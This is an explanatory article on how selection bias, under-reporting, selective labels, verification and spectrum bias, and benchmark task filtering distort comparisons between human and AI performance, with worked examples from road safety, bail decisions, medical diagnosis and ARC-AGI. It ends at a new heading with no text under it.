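If 600 people are on the police list, 500 are on the hospital list and 300 are on both, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000. The two lists contain 800 different people, so about 200 are on neither. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* applied this method to Malawi, where police records gave 0.075 road deaths per 1,000 people per year and hospital records gave 0.051. The capture-recapture estimate was 0.192 to 0.209, higher than the two recorded rates added together.

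The independence assumption is often false. If police call an ambulance to the crashes they attend, people on one list are more likely to be on the other. If this raises the overlap in the example from 300 to 400, the estimate falls to 750, even though the true number is still 1,000. *Estimation of the burden of out-of-hospital traumatic cardiac arrest in Karachi, Pakistan* warns of this problem, because ambulances took most of their patients to the same hospitals that supplied the second list.

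The method also assumes that every case has the same chance of getting onto a list. *Understanding traffic crash under reporting* cites Danish figures showing that police record 97% of road deaths, 48% of injuries to car occupants and only 10% of injuries to cyclists. Suppose that each of 100 serious injuries has a 90% chance of appearing on each list, and each of 900 minor injuries has a 10% chance. Each list will have 180 cases, with 90 on both, so the estimate is 360 instead of 1,000. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct totals of 100 and 900, but researchers can do this only if they know which differences between cases affect their chance of being listed.

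Matching errors usually have the opposite effect. If a hospital misspells a name and researchers fail to match it to the police record, the overlap looks too small and the estimate is too high.

Hospital records could improve the human benchmark for robotaxis. Scanlon and colleagues describe a San Francisco project that found no city police report for 39% of vehicle occupants with severe injuries. If the hospital and police records were independent, the true number of such injuries would be about 1.6 times the police figure. The project defines "severe" differently from Waymo, so this multiple can't be used directly as a correction, but it suggests that the unadjusted human rate for serious injuries may be much too low.

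### Other records of mistakes and misconduct

The same bias can affect any comparison in which human failures are known only from reports. Suppose a bank reviews every decision by an AI agent and finds 5 rule violations per 1,000. It learns of employees' violations only when someone complains, which happens for 2 decisions per 1,000. The agent appears to break rules 2.5 times as often as employees do, but it breaks them less often if fewer than 40% of employees' violations lead to complaints. To find out, the bank could have the same reviewers check random samples of the agent's and employees' decisions.

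The closest published example again involves cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, to calculate 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles. It compares this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but urges caution. The database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, which makes the AI look worse, but it presumably also lacks many minor crashes that attracted no attention, which has the opposite effect. The mileage covers only California, while the incidents come from several places.

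Better reporting alone wouldn't make such figures comparable. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that regulators collect incident reports to spot problems, and that a fair comparison also needs data on how much each system was used and under what conditions. For driverless cars, that means at least the miles driven in each location. For employees and AI agents, it means the number and difficulty of the decisions each handled, which complaint files don't usually record.

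## What happens when outcomes are known only for cases a human picked out?

Some outcomes are missing because someone's decision prevented them. They differ from unreported crashes, which did happen and whose number researchers can estimate. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have skipped court or committed a crime if released. When a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment to record. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because they are known only for cases in which a human made a particular decision.

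Selective labels make it hard to tell whether an AI system would have decided better than the human, because the human's decisions determined which cases have known outcomes. The problem is milder in medicine, where an illness exists whether or not anyone tests for it. But doctors mostly test patients they suspect are ill, so the illnesses they miss tend to stay out of the data.

### Judges and bail

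American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant can go home until the trial. The decision depends largely on what the defendant would do if released, which a model trained on past cases might predict better than a judge. Researchers can look up what happened when a judge released someone the model would have detained, but they have no such record for defendants the judge detained and the model would have released.

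*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. The repayment data could show whether a model was right to reject borrowers whom the loan officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve applicants the officers had turned away.

Researchers can reliably estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record only if the judge had no useful information beyond the file. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 70 who come to the hearing with a relative or employer, and detains the other 30. Of the 70 released, 7 reoffend, but 12 of the 30 detained would have reoffended if released. Applying the released group's 10% rate to the 30 gives 3 reoffenders instead of 12. If a model released all 100, the estimate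 would be 10 reoffenders, when the true number is 19.

The error favours the model whenever the judge used unrecorded facts well. If the judge's impressions were mostly prejudice, the error could disappear or favour the judge.

### The contraction method

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to compare models with judges without filling in missing outcomes. The method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If cases go to whichever judge is on duty, lenient and strict judges should see similar defendants. Researchers can then take the people released by the lenient judges and let the model choose which of them to detain.

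Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 reoffend or miss court. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, of whom 14 do so. The model ranks the lenient judges' 90 by risk and removes the 10 riskiest. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18 who reoffended or missed court, 12 remain among the 80 still released. That is 2 fewer than the strict judges had with the same number of releases.

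The release rates have to be equal because strictness alone prevents failures. A judge who detained everybody would have none. In the example, removing 10 people at random would have prevented about 2 of the 18 failures, leaving 16. The strict judges did better than chance, with 14 failures, and the model did better than the judges, with 12. All of these outcomes really happened, so it doesn't matter that the judges knew things the model didn't.

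The best-known results come from New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimated that a model could reduce failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures. A failure here mainly means missing court, the risk New York law told judges to consider. The estimates come from a simulation that had to fill in outcomes for detained defendants. Contraction supports the claim that the model could beat stricter judges, but it doesn't confirm the exact size of the gain.

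*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and summarises the finding more cautiously, as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges. A later analysis of New York judges by the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That figure is a minimum, so the other judges may also predict poorly, but it doesn't show that the typical judge is worse than a model.

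### Objections to contraction

Contraction tests the model combined with the lenient judges' decisions. The judges had already detained 10 of the 100 people, so the model could choose only from the 90 they released. If it had chosen from all 100, it might have released 5 of those 10 and detained 5 more of the others.

Suppose 2 of those 5 others were failures. The model would then have 10 known failures among 75 people, plus 0 to 5 more among the 5 whose outcomes nobody saw. Its total would be between 10 and 15, compared with 14 for the strict judges. The data support using the model to tighten lenient judges' decisions, but they can't show whether it should replace judges.

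D’Amour explains a method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that calculates this kind of range. When there is one group of human decision-makers, the gap between the best and worst possible results for the model, compared with those humans, is

width = (1 + ℓ) × P(human detains and model releases)

Here ℓ measures how bad it is to detain someone needlessly, relative to releasing someone who then fails. In the example, the model releases 5% of defendants against the lenient judges' decision. If only failures matter, ℓ is 0 and the width is 5 points. If needless detention is just as bad, ℓ is 1 and the width is 10 points, because each unknown case could be the model's mistake or the judge's.

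Data from two randomly assigned groups of decision-makers can narrow the range. Among the cases the model would accept, researchers can count successes from the group with more observed successes and failures from the group with more observed failures. D'Amour notes that this gives a tighter range than Lakkaraju and colleagues' suggestion of using only the most lenient group.

Two groups of humans are easier to compare. If researchers randomly choose which judges get AI advice, both groups should see the same proportion of people who would fail if released. Suppose the advised judges release as many people as the others but have 2 fewer failures per 100 defendants. Then they must have detained 2 more people who would have failed and 2 fewer who wouldn't. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in accuracy without knowing what any detained person would have done.

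Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used this approach in a randomised trial of a bail risk score. The score didn't make judges' decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a language model gave worse results. This doesn't necessarily contradict the New York findings, because the risk score was a simple points system, while the New York model was trained on a very large number of local cases.

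Contraction also fails if lenient judges get easier cases. If they work the shifts when police bring in mostly minor offenders, the 90 defendants they release will include few failures even if neither the judges nor the model can predict risk well. The model's result starts from those 90, so it will look too good. The method also needs lenient judges who have handled many cases, and it can't test a release rate higher than theirs.

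Another objection is that who stays in jail depends on more than a judge's prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that judges often set money bail, and defendants who can't raise the money may stay in jail. Some of the 20 defendants the strict judges detained might have gone home if they had had $500. Replacing those judges' predictions with a model's wouldn't have the simulated effect unless the court also changed how it uses money bail.

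Judges may also care about things the model doesn't predict. A judge who worries most about violence might release someone likely to miss court and detain someone who is more dangerous but less likely to miss it. Scoring the judge and the model only on missed court dates would make the judge look like a poor predictor.

### Verification bias

In medicine, the missing outcomes often exist, but nobody has looked for them. Verification bias is the error in measured accuracy when researchers learn the true answer mainly for cases that someone has already judged positive. It is common in studies of diagnostic tests, according to Arifin and Yusof's *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (2025).

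Suppose a doctor reads scans from 1,000 patients and flags 100 as suspicious. All 100 have a biopsy, and 60 turn out to be ill. Of the 900 patients without a flag, only 90 have a biopsy, and 3 of those 90 turn out to be ill.

| | Patients | Biopsies | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 3 | 87 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a doctor flags. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the doctor flagged 60 of the 63 who were ill, a sensitivity of 95%. But only a tenth of the unflagged patients had a biopsy, so the doctor probably missed about 30 ill people instead of 3. The correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983 replaces the 3 with 30, which lowers sensitivity to 60/90, or 67%.

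Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the doctor correctly leaves unflagged, changes in the opposite direction. Among the patients with biopsies it is 87/127, or 69%, but scaling the 87 up to 870 raises it to 870/910, or 96%. The raw data therefore greatly understate the share of illness the doctor misses and greatly overstate the share of healthy people the doctor wrongly flags.

In general, the corrected sensitivity is

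P(ill | flagged) × P(flagged) / [P(ill | flagged) × P(flagged) + P(ill | not flagged) × P(not flagged)]

Here that is 0.6 × 0.1 divided by (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.033 × 0.9), which is again 67%. The correction works if doctors chose patients for biopsy at random within each group, because the share of ill people in a group then doesn't depend on how many biopsies the group had. For the same reason, 60% of flagged patients are ill both before and after the correction.

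The effect can be large in practice. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* evaluated ultrasound screening for rheumatic heart disease, a form of valve damage that can follow a throat infection. Most people whose screening scan looked normal never had a confirmatory scan. In an analysis that used one expert's reading of the confirmatory scans as the true answer, screening appeared to have a sensitivity of 78.8% and a specificity of 89.5%. After the researchers filled in the missing results statistically, sensitivity fell to 55.6% and specificity rose to 96.5%.

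### Scoring a model on the same patients

If researchers test an AI model on the 190 patients who had biopsies, the model's results will also be wrong, but usually by a different amount. Suppose the model flags 50 of the 60 ill patients whom the doctor flagged and 10 of the 30 whom the doctor missed. It also clears 20 of the 40 healthy patients whom the doctor flagged and 850 of the 870 whom the doctor cleared. Overall, it finds 60 of the 90 ill patients and clears 870 of the 910 healthy ones, the same totals as the doctor.

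But only a tenth of the patients without a flag get a biopsy, so we expect the model's recorded sensitivity to be 51/63 and its recorded specificity to be 105/127.

| | Doctor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity among patients with biopsies | 95% | 81% |
| Corrected sensitivity | 67% | 67% |
| Specificity among patients with biopsies | 69% | 83% |
| Corrected specificity | 96% | 96% |

The doctor and the model are equally good at finding illness and at avoiding false alarms, but the doctor appears to find much more illness and the model appears to raise fewer false alarms. The doctor's figures are further from the truth because the doctor's own flags decided who had a biopsy. Both measured sensitivities are too high, so a study that reported only the model's results would still overstate how much illness the model finds. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve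 diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, warns that AI systems tested only on patients who had surgery probably look more accurate than they are.

The bias is worst when only the patients the doctor flagged have biopsies. Every confirmed case is then one the doctor caught, so the doctor's measured sensitivity is 100% and no model can beat it. If researchers also assume that everyone without a biopsy is healthy, the 10 ill patients whom the model found and the doctor missed will count as the model's false alarms.

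### How far to trust the correction

The corrected figure of 67% depends on only three ill patients. A 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 90 runs from about 0.7% to 9.4%, so the doctor could have missed anywhere from about 6 to 85 people. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 41% to 91%.

Real corrections can be nearly as uncertain. *An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy* tested a screening method for spinal cord damage in the neck. About 83% of patients who screened positive had an MRI, compared with 20% of those who screened negative. The corrected sensitivity was 87.4%, with a confidence interval from 67.1% to 100%.

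The assumption of random checking may also be false. Doctors who order a biopsy for someone with a normal scan often have a reason, such as weight loss or a family history. If the 90 unflagged patients with biopsies were more likely to be ill than the other 810, scaling up their results would exaggerate how many cases the doctor missed. If only 9 of the other 810 were ill, for example, the doctor would have missed 12 people, and the true sensitivity would be 60/72, or 83%. Without any assumption about the 810, we know only that sensitivity is between 7% and 95%.

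### A recent study of heart patients

Selective testing can also make a model learn the wrong thing. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm many cases only with an invasive test in which they pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. In the emergency department data, 2,437 visits led to this test within ten days, and 65,854 led to neither this test nor a stress test.

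The researchers trained three models to predict which of the tested patients would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 on tested patients. On untested patients, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting death or another major heart problem within 30 days, which means they tended to rank patients who had these outcomes below those who didn't.

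Schubert and colleagues explain this by the reasons for testing. Some forms of the illness don't show up on an ECG, so doctors test those patients because of symptoms or blood results. Suppose 2% of patients with a normal ECG have a hidden form of the illness, and doctors test half of them but only 1% of the healthy ones. Then

odds of illness if tested = (2/98) × (50%/1%) = 1.02

About half the tested patients with a normal ECG are ill, compared with 1% of the untested ones. If 30% of tested patients with a suspicious ECG are ill, a model trained only on tested patients will rate those with a normal ECG as higher risk. Epidemiologists call testing a collider because both the ECG and the hidden illness affect it. Looking only at tested patients creates a link between the two that doesn't exist among patients in general.

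To check this explanation, the researchers trained other models on Chinese patients, each to detect a different form of the illness. A model trained to detect a completely or almost completely blocked artery, which often shows on an ECG, scored 0.71 on the untested American patients. One trained to detect unstable angina, which often doesn't show, scored 0.31.

These results fit the explanation well but don't prove that selective testing caused the whole reversal. The outcomes for tested and untested patients were different, and Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that people can have a major heart problem for other reasons. Some untested patients may have been too frail for an invasive test and died of something else.

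The study shows how misleading a comparison between doctors and models could be if it included only the patients whom doctors chose to test. It doesn't show whether the models would predict better than doctors, because it didn't measure how well doctors predicted.

Reweighting might not fix this problem. In the researchers' simulation, weights based only on the ECG did not prevent the reversal. Weights that also used the doctors' extra information did, but real records often lack that information.

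Selective testing can also make a model look worse than it is. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulates a tool that tells doctors when a laboratory test is unnecessary because its result is predictable. Once doctors follow the advice, only the hard cases still produce results, and the tool's AUROC appears up to 20% too low. The paper's solution is to withhold a small share of the alerts at random. If the tool withholds 5%, each result from those cases counts 20 times.

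A similar approach could improve a human baseline. A hospital could give a confirmatory scan to a random sample of patients whose first scan looked normal, and a lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants its staff had rejected. But courts could hardly release a random sample of defendants whom judges considered dangerous.

### When no correction is possible

Reweighting can't help if humans never choose anyone from some group. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses this problem, which affects defendants who are ineligible for bail. It suggests that if experts consistently make the same decision about a type of case, and their agreement seems to come from expertise, researchers can treat that decision as correct. This may help train a model, but it can't show whether the model is better than the experts, because it assumes they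 are right.

If the humans used unrecorded facts to pick cases, the data may allow only a range of possible answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges. A wide range may not show whether the model does better or worse than the humans. A single answer requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, selection is unrelated to the outcome and everyone has some chance of being selected.

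Even complete records can be misleading if the human's decision changed the outcome. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1990s project that predicted deaths from pneumonia. One algorithm learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because doctors often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The records of deaths were accurate, but the patients had received different treatment. Judged against those records, a model that rated the asthma patients low-risk would look right, and the doctors who had rushed them to intensive care would look overcautious.

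If doctors expect that a comatose patient won't recover after a cardiac arrest and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct, even if the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) notes that existing methods for selective labels don't reveal the true outcome for such patients. It uses experts' judgements of what would have happened with continued life support. Those judgements may be the best evidence available, but a model's prediction that differs from them could still be right.

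## How does the choice of test cases tilt the comparison?

A human score depends on the cases as well as on the people tested. The same doctor might correctly diagnose nearly everyone in a morning clinic but misdiagnose most of the puzzling cases in a medical journal. In court and hospital records, past human decisions determine which cases have known outcomes. In a designed test, researchers, journal editors or benchmark builders pick the cases, and their choices can favour either the humans or the AI.

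The covariance formula for selected people also works for selected cases. Let H be the share of people who would get a case right, M the AI's success rate on that case, and S equal 1 if the case is in the test and 0 otherwise. Then

human lead in the test − true human lead = Cov(H − M, S) / P(S = 1)

Hard cases distort the comparison only if they lower the human and AI scores by different amounts. This happens when people find the cases hard and the AI doesn't, or the reverse.

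### Spectrum bias

Spectrum bias is the error that comes from testing on a different mix of easy and hard cases than the one found in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. Most diseases come in degrees, and mistakes are most common with patients near the borderline. A pregnancy test, for example, would look more accurate in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because few women at the clinic are in the very early stages.

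Usher-Smith and colleagues also imagine a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds that the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. Another study tries the same test on the general population and gets 72% and 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with a cough or sore throat have a bacterial infection, the chance that a positive result is correct is

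(0.10 × 0.97) / (0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.03) = 78%

with the first study's figures, but only 50% with the second's.

The effect can be large in real data. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms. The 14-fold figure is presumably a ratio of odds, since a percentage could hardly rise that much. The paper also notes that a result from a narrow group can be valid for that group.

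Tests of radiologists often include many more images with disease than a clinic would see, because a realistic set would contain very few cancers. This can reverse a comparison even if nobody's sensitivity or specificity changes. Suppose a doctor and an AI system have these results:

| | Doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 97% | 90% |
| Share of all images read correctly if 50% show cancer | 88.5% | 90.0% |
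| Share of all images read correctly if 1% show cancer | 96.8% | 90.0% |

The AI looks slightly better than the doctor on the enriched set. Among 10,000 ordinary patients, it would find 10 more cancers but raise 990 false alarms, compared with the doctor's 297.

Sensitivity and specificity may shift too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which one or the other varied with the prevalence of the disease about a third of the time. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. If that held from 1% to 50%, specificity would be about 5 to 25 points lower on the enriched set.

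### Microsoft's diagnostic puzzles

Testing doctors on puzzle cases from medical journals usually lowers their scores. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) used 304 consecutive cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series to test Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors with different roles. Using consecutive cases kept the researchers from picking ones that suited their system, but the journal had already chosen the cases for difficulty and teaching value.

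Each case began with a two- or three-sentence summary. The doctor or AI system could then ask questions and order tests. Another language model, which had the full case file, gave only the information they requested. A separate model judged whether the final diagnosis was close enough to lead to the right treatment.

The 21 doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted only the 56 newest cases and were right 19.9% of the time. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3, was right about 80% of the time in a low-cost version and 85.5% in its most accurate one. Those figures cover all 304 cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on the newest 56, so the difference in cases didn't cause the lead. Unfinished work didn't cause it either. The doctors completed an average of 36 cases each, but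 in random order, so the ones they didn't reach shouldn't have been harder.

The best of the 21 doctors scored 41%. If they had all been equally good and had each done 36 cases, the top score would have been about 33% through luck alone, so some were probably better at these puzzles than others. Recruiting only the better ones would have raised the human score, though apparently not close to 80%.

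Specialists might have raised the human baseline more. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists because the cases covered so many fields, but they acknowledge that a generalist might refer a complex case to a specialist. They ask whether AI should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital team. Under the study-base rule, it should be compared with whoever would otherwise have made the diagnosis, which for most of these patients was probably a team. A lone generalist is a better baseline for a remote clinic with no specialists to call.

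None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. They say they don't know whether the gains would carry over to everyday conditions. Suppose 1% of a generalist's patients are hard cases like these, and doctors correctly diagnose 20% of the hard cases and 95% of everyone else, or 94% overall. An AI system that correctly diagnosed 80% of the hard cases would score 90% overall if it were right about 90% of the other patients, and 97% if it were right about 97% of them. Whether it beat the doctors overall would depend almost entirely on its accuracy with the kinds of patients the test left out.

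The most common complaint about the study is that the doctors weren't allowed to use search engines, language models or other online sources, which makes the test unequal if doctors normally look things up. That complaint isn't about selection, but the choice of cases made some such rule necessary, because the journal's answers are online and a search might have found them.

A newer version of the research appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that the AI system was right in 83% of cases, and generalists who could consult reference materials in 36%. If the doctors and cases were similar to those in the earlier version, reference materials would explain most of the rise from 20% to 36%. The AI's lead would then be about 47 points instead of 60, and the questions about specialists and ordinary patients would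 remain.

### From case studies to an emergency room

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested a preview of o1, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, on both written cases and patients from an ordinary emergency department. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an early version of their paper, describes a baseline of hundreds of physicians for the written cases. For the emergency cases, the researchers chose patients at random and asked the model and experienced doctors for second opinions at triage, at the first examination by a doctor, and at admission.

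Reason's *AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests* (2026) gives results from the final version, which *Science* published in April.

| Cases | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Case studies: right diagnosis on the list of possibilities | 78% | about 30% |
| Five written cases: average score for planning next steps | 89% | 34% |
| Emergency patients at triage: exact or very close diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50% |

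The model's lead was 48 points on the case studies and 12 to 17 points on the emergency patients. Spectrum bias would produce this pattern, but the experiments also used different doctors and scoring, so the choice of cases may not explain the whole difference.

The emergency patients were selected at random, so none were picked for being interesting. But they all came from one large teaching hospital, where patients may be sicker than average, and the model was compared with only two doctors. With 76 patients, the three percentages represent 51, 42 and 38 correct diagnoses, so the model's lead over the better doctor could be partly luck. The model also did best relative to the doctors at triage, so quoting that result alone favours the model. Even so, a model from 2024 did at least about as well as the doctors on patients whom no editor had selected, and current models would probably do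 better.

### The paper that drew a reply from the American Medical Association

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. It argues that AI already matches or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests, and that AI working alone will likely provide better care than doctors, whether or not they use AI.

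Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reviews other people's studies, so its evidence depends on the cases and doctors in each. One is the Microsoft study, which used 56 journal puzzles. In another, o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. The extra 75 cases can't explain that gap, because even if o3 got all of them right, it would still have been right on about half of the other 302. In a third study, which used 159 simulated examinations, physicians judged Google's AMIE system better than doctors at drawing out patients' complaints, with favourable ratings of 97% against 50%.

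Landymore (2026) reports in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* that John Whyte, the association's chief executive, raised two objections to the essay by Emanuel and his co-authors. He said that some of the studies it cites were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some contradicted its conclusions. Judges can be blinded in a simulation too. The objection to simulated patients is stronger, and Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also mention a few studies in which doctors matched or beat AI.

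To produce a written case, someone chooses the patient, and then someone who usually knows the diagnosis chooses which facts to include. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on medical AI, agrees that AI will often win when it gets "a curated set of facts", but doubts that patients know which facts matter. He points to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople described the case than when it received a written summary.

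In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler argue that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on somebody else's symptoms and turned "the worst headache of their life" into a bad headache. They argue that someone who really had that headache would have said it was the worst of their life. They also cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI system questioned the patients online. Its treatment recommendations were rated higher than those of the doctors, who could see what the AI had recommended.

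Those real patients were also a selected group. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study for covering mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints in virtual urgent care. The judges weren't blinded, and the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low.

Leaving out the 21% of cases where the AI isn't confident could reverse the result. Suppose doctors are right 72% of the time on every kind of case, while the AI is right 80% of the time when it is confident and would be right 40% of the time on the rest. The AI leads by 8 points on the cases it answers, but over all cases it would score 0.79 × 80% + 0.21 × 40% = 71.6%, slightly below the doctors. This matters for a claim that AI should work alone, but not for a service that passes the uncertain cases to a doctor.

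Even when researchers choose the cases well, a better score on a task may not make patients healthier. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, raises this problem in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, AI support improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures.

Both sides have a stake in the argument. Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, has invested in OpenAI and the medical AI company Curai Health. Another co-author, Neal Khosla, runs Curai. The American Medical Association represents doctors. Judging by the essay's evidence, AI is clearly better than individual generalists at solving difficult written cases. The claim that it would do better alone with ordinary patients has much less support, though the Boston results make it more plausible than critics of the simulations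 allow.

### A trial in ordinary breast screening

A randomised trial in routine care avoids many of these problems. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The trial randomly assigned each woman's scan to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

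In a randomized screening trial, AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, with no more false alarms. The women came for ordinary screening, so cancer was as rare as it normally is and nobody had removed the borderline scans. Random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of patients. The radiologists were doing their usual job, with real consequences for mistakes. The trial also reduced verification bias by counting cancers found between screenings as missed.

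Some selection remains, since the results apply to women who attend screening and to clinics like those that took part. In the human baseline, two radiologists read each scan, which is probably a higher standard than the single reader usual in the United States.

The improvement in sensitivity needs some care too. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the two sensitivities, this implies that AI-supported reading found about 29% more cancers at screening:

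0.88 × (80.5 / 19.5) / (73.8 / 26.2) = 1.29

Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. Finding them raises the measured sensitivity even if the number of missed cancers stays the same.

The trial compared radiologists who had AI support with pairs of radiologists who didn't. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the software is better than a radiologist, though it is sometimes cited as a case of AI beating doctors. It also can't test the *JAMA* essay's claim that a doctor's involvement makes a superior AI system worse. It is good evidence for using AI the way the clinics did, especially since interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

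### Keeping the tasks that people can solve

Benchmark builders often try out tasks on people and drop those that too many fail. This is reasonable because a task that nobody can solve may be broken, but it also raises the human score.

Suppose 90% of people can solve each of the easy tasks in a pool and 30% can solve each of the hard ones, with equal numbers of both. The average person scores 60%. The builder gives every task to two testers and keeps only those that both solve. That keeps 0.9² = 81% of the easy tasks and 0.3² = 9% of the hard ones, so 90% of the remaining tasks are easy. New people would average

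0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

The two testers, however, score 100% because the builder removed every task they got wrong. Of the 40 points between 60% and 100%, 24 come from making the test easier and 16 from counting the testers' lucky successes. A model that solves 70% of both kinds of task scores 10 points above the average person on the original pool, but on the filtered test it scores 14 points below new people and 30 below the testers.

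ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Its builders kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, so a human panel can be said to solve 100% of them. But the average test-taker scored about 60%.

This is a much weaker filter than requiring every tester to succeed. If ten people tried each task in the imaginary pool, nearly all the easy tasks and 85% of the hard ones would have at least two solvers. New people would average 62% on the remaining tasks, hardly more than before, but the panel still gets 100% because each task counts as solved if any two people solved it.

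In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That is 4 points below the panel but about 36 points above the average person. In 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3%, far below both the panel and the average person.

The same distinction matters for ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. These models could already be ahead of the average person despite scoring below 100%, because the finding that humans can solve every environment doesn't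 mean that a typical person would solve them all. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

METR applied a mild version of this filter to its shortest tasks. Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 tasks that take people less than a minute, had three or four employees try each one, and dropped the five that more than one person failed. The employees succeeded in 95% of the attempts that METR counted. If those attempts cover only the 66 remaining tasks, the success rate on all 71 was at most about 91%, because people failed at least half their attempts at the five dropped tasks. This should barely affect METR's current time horizons, since recent models' horizons depend on tasks that take hours.

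### Keeping the tasks that models fail

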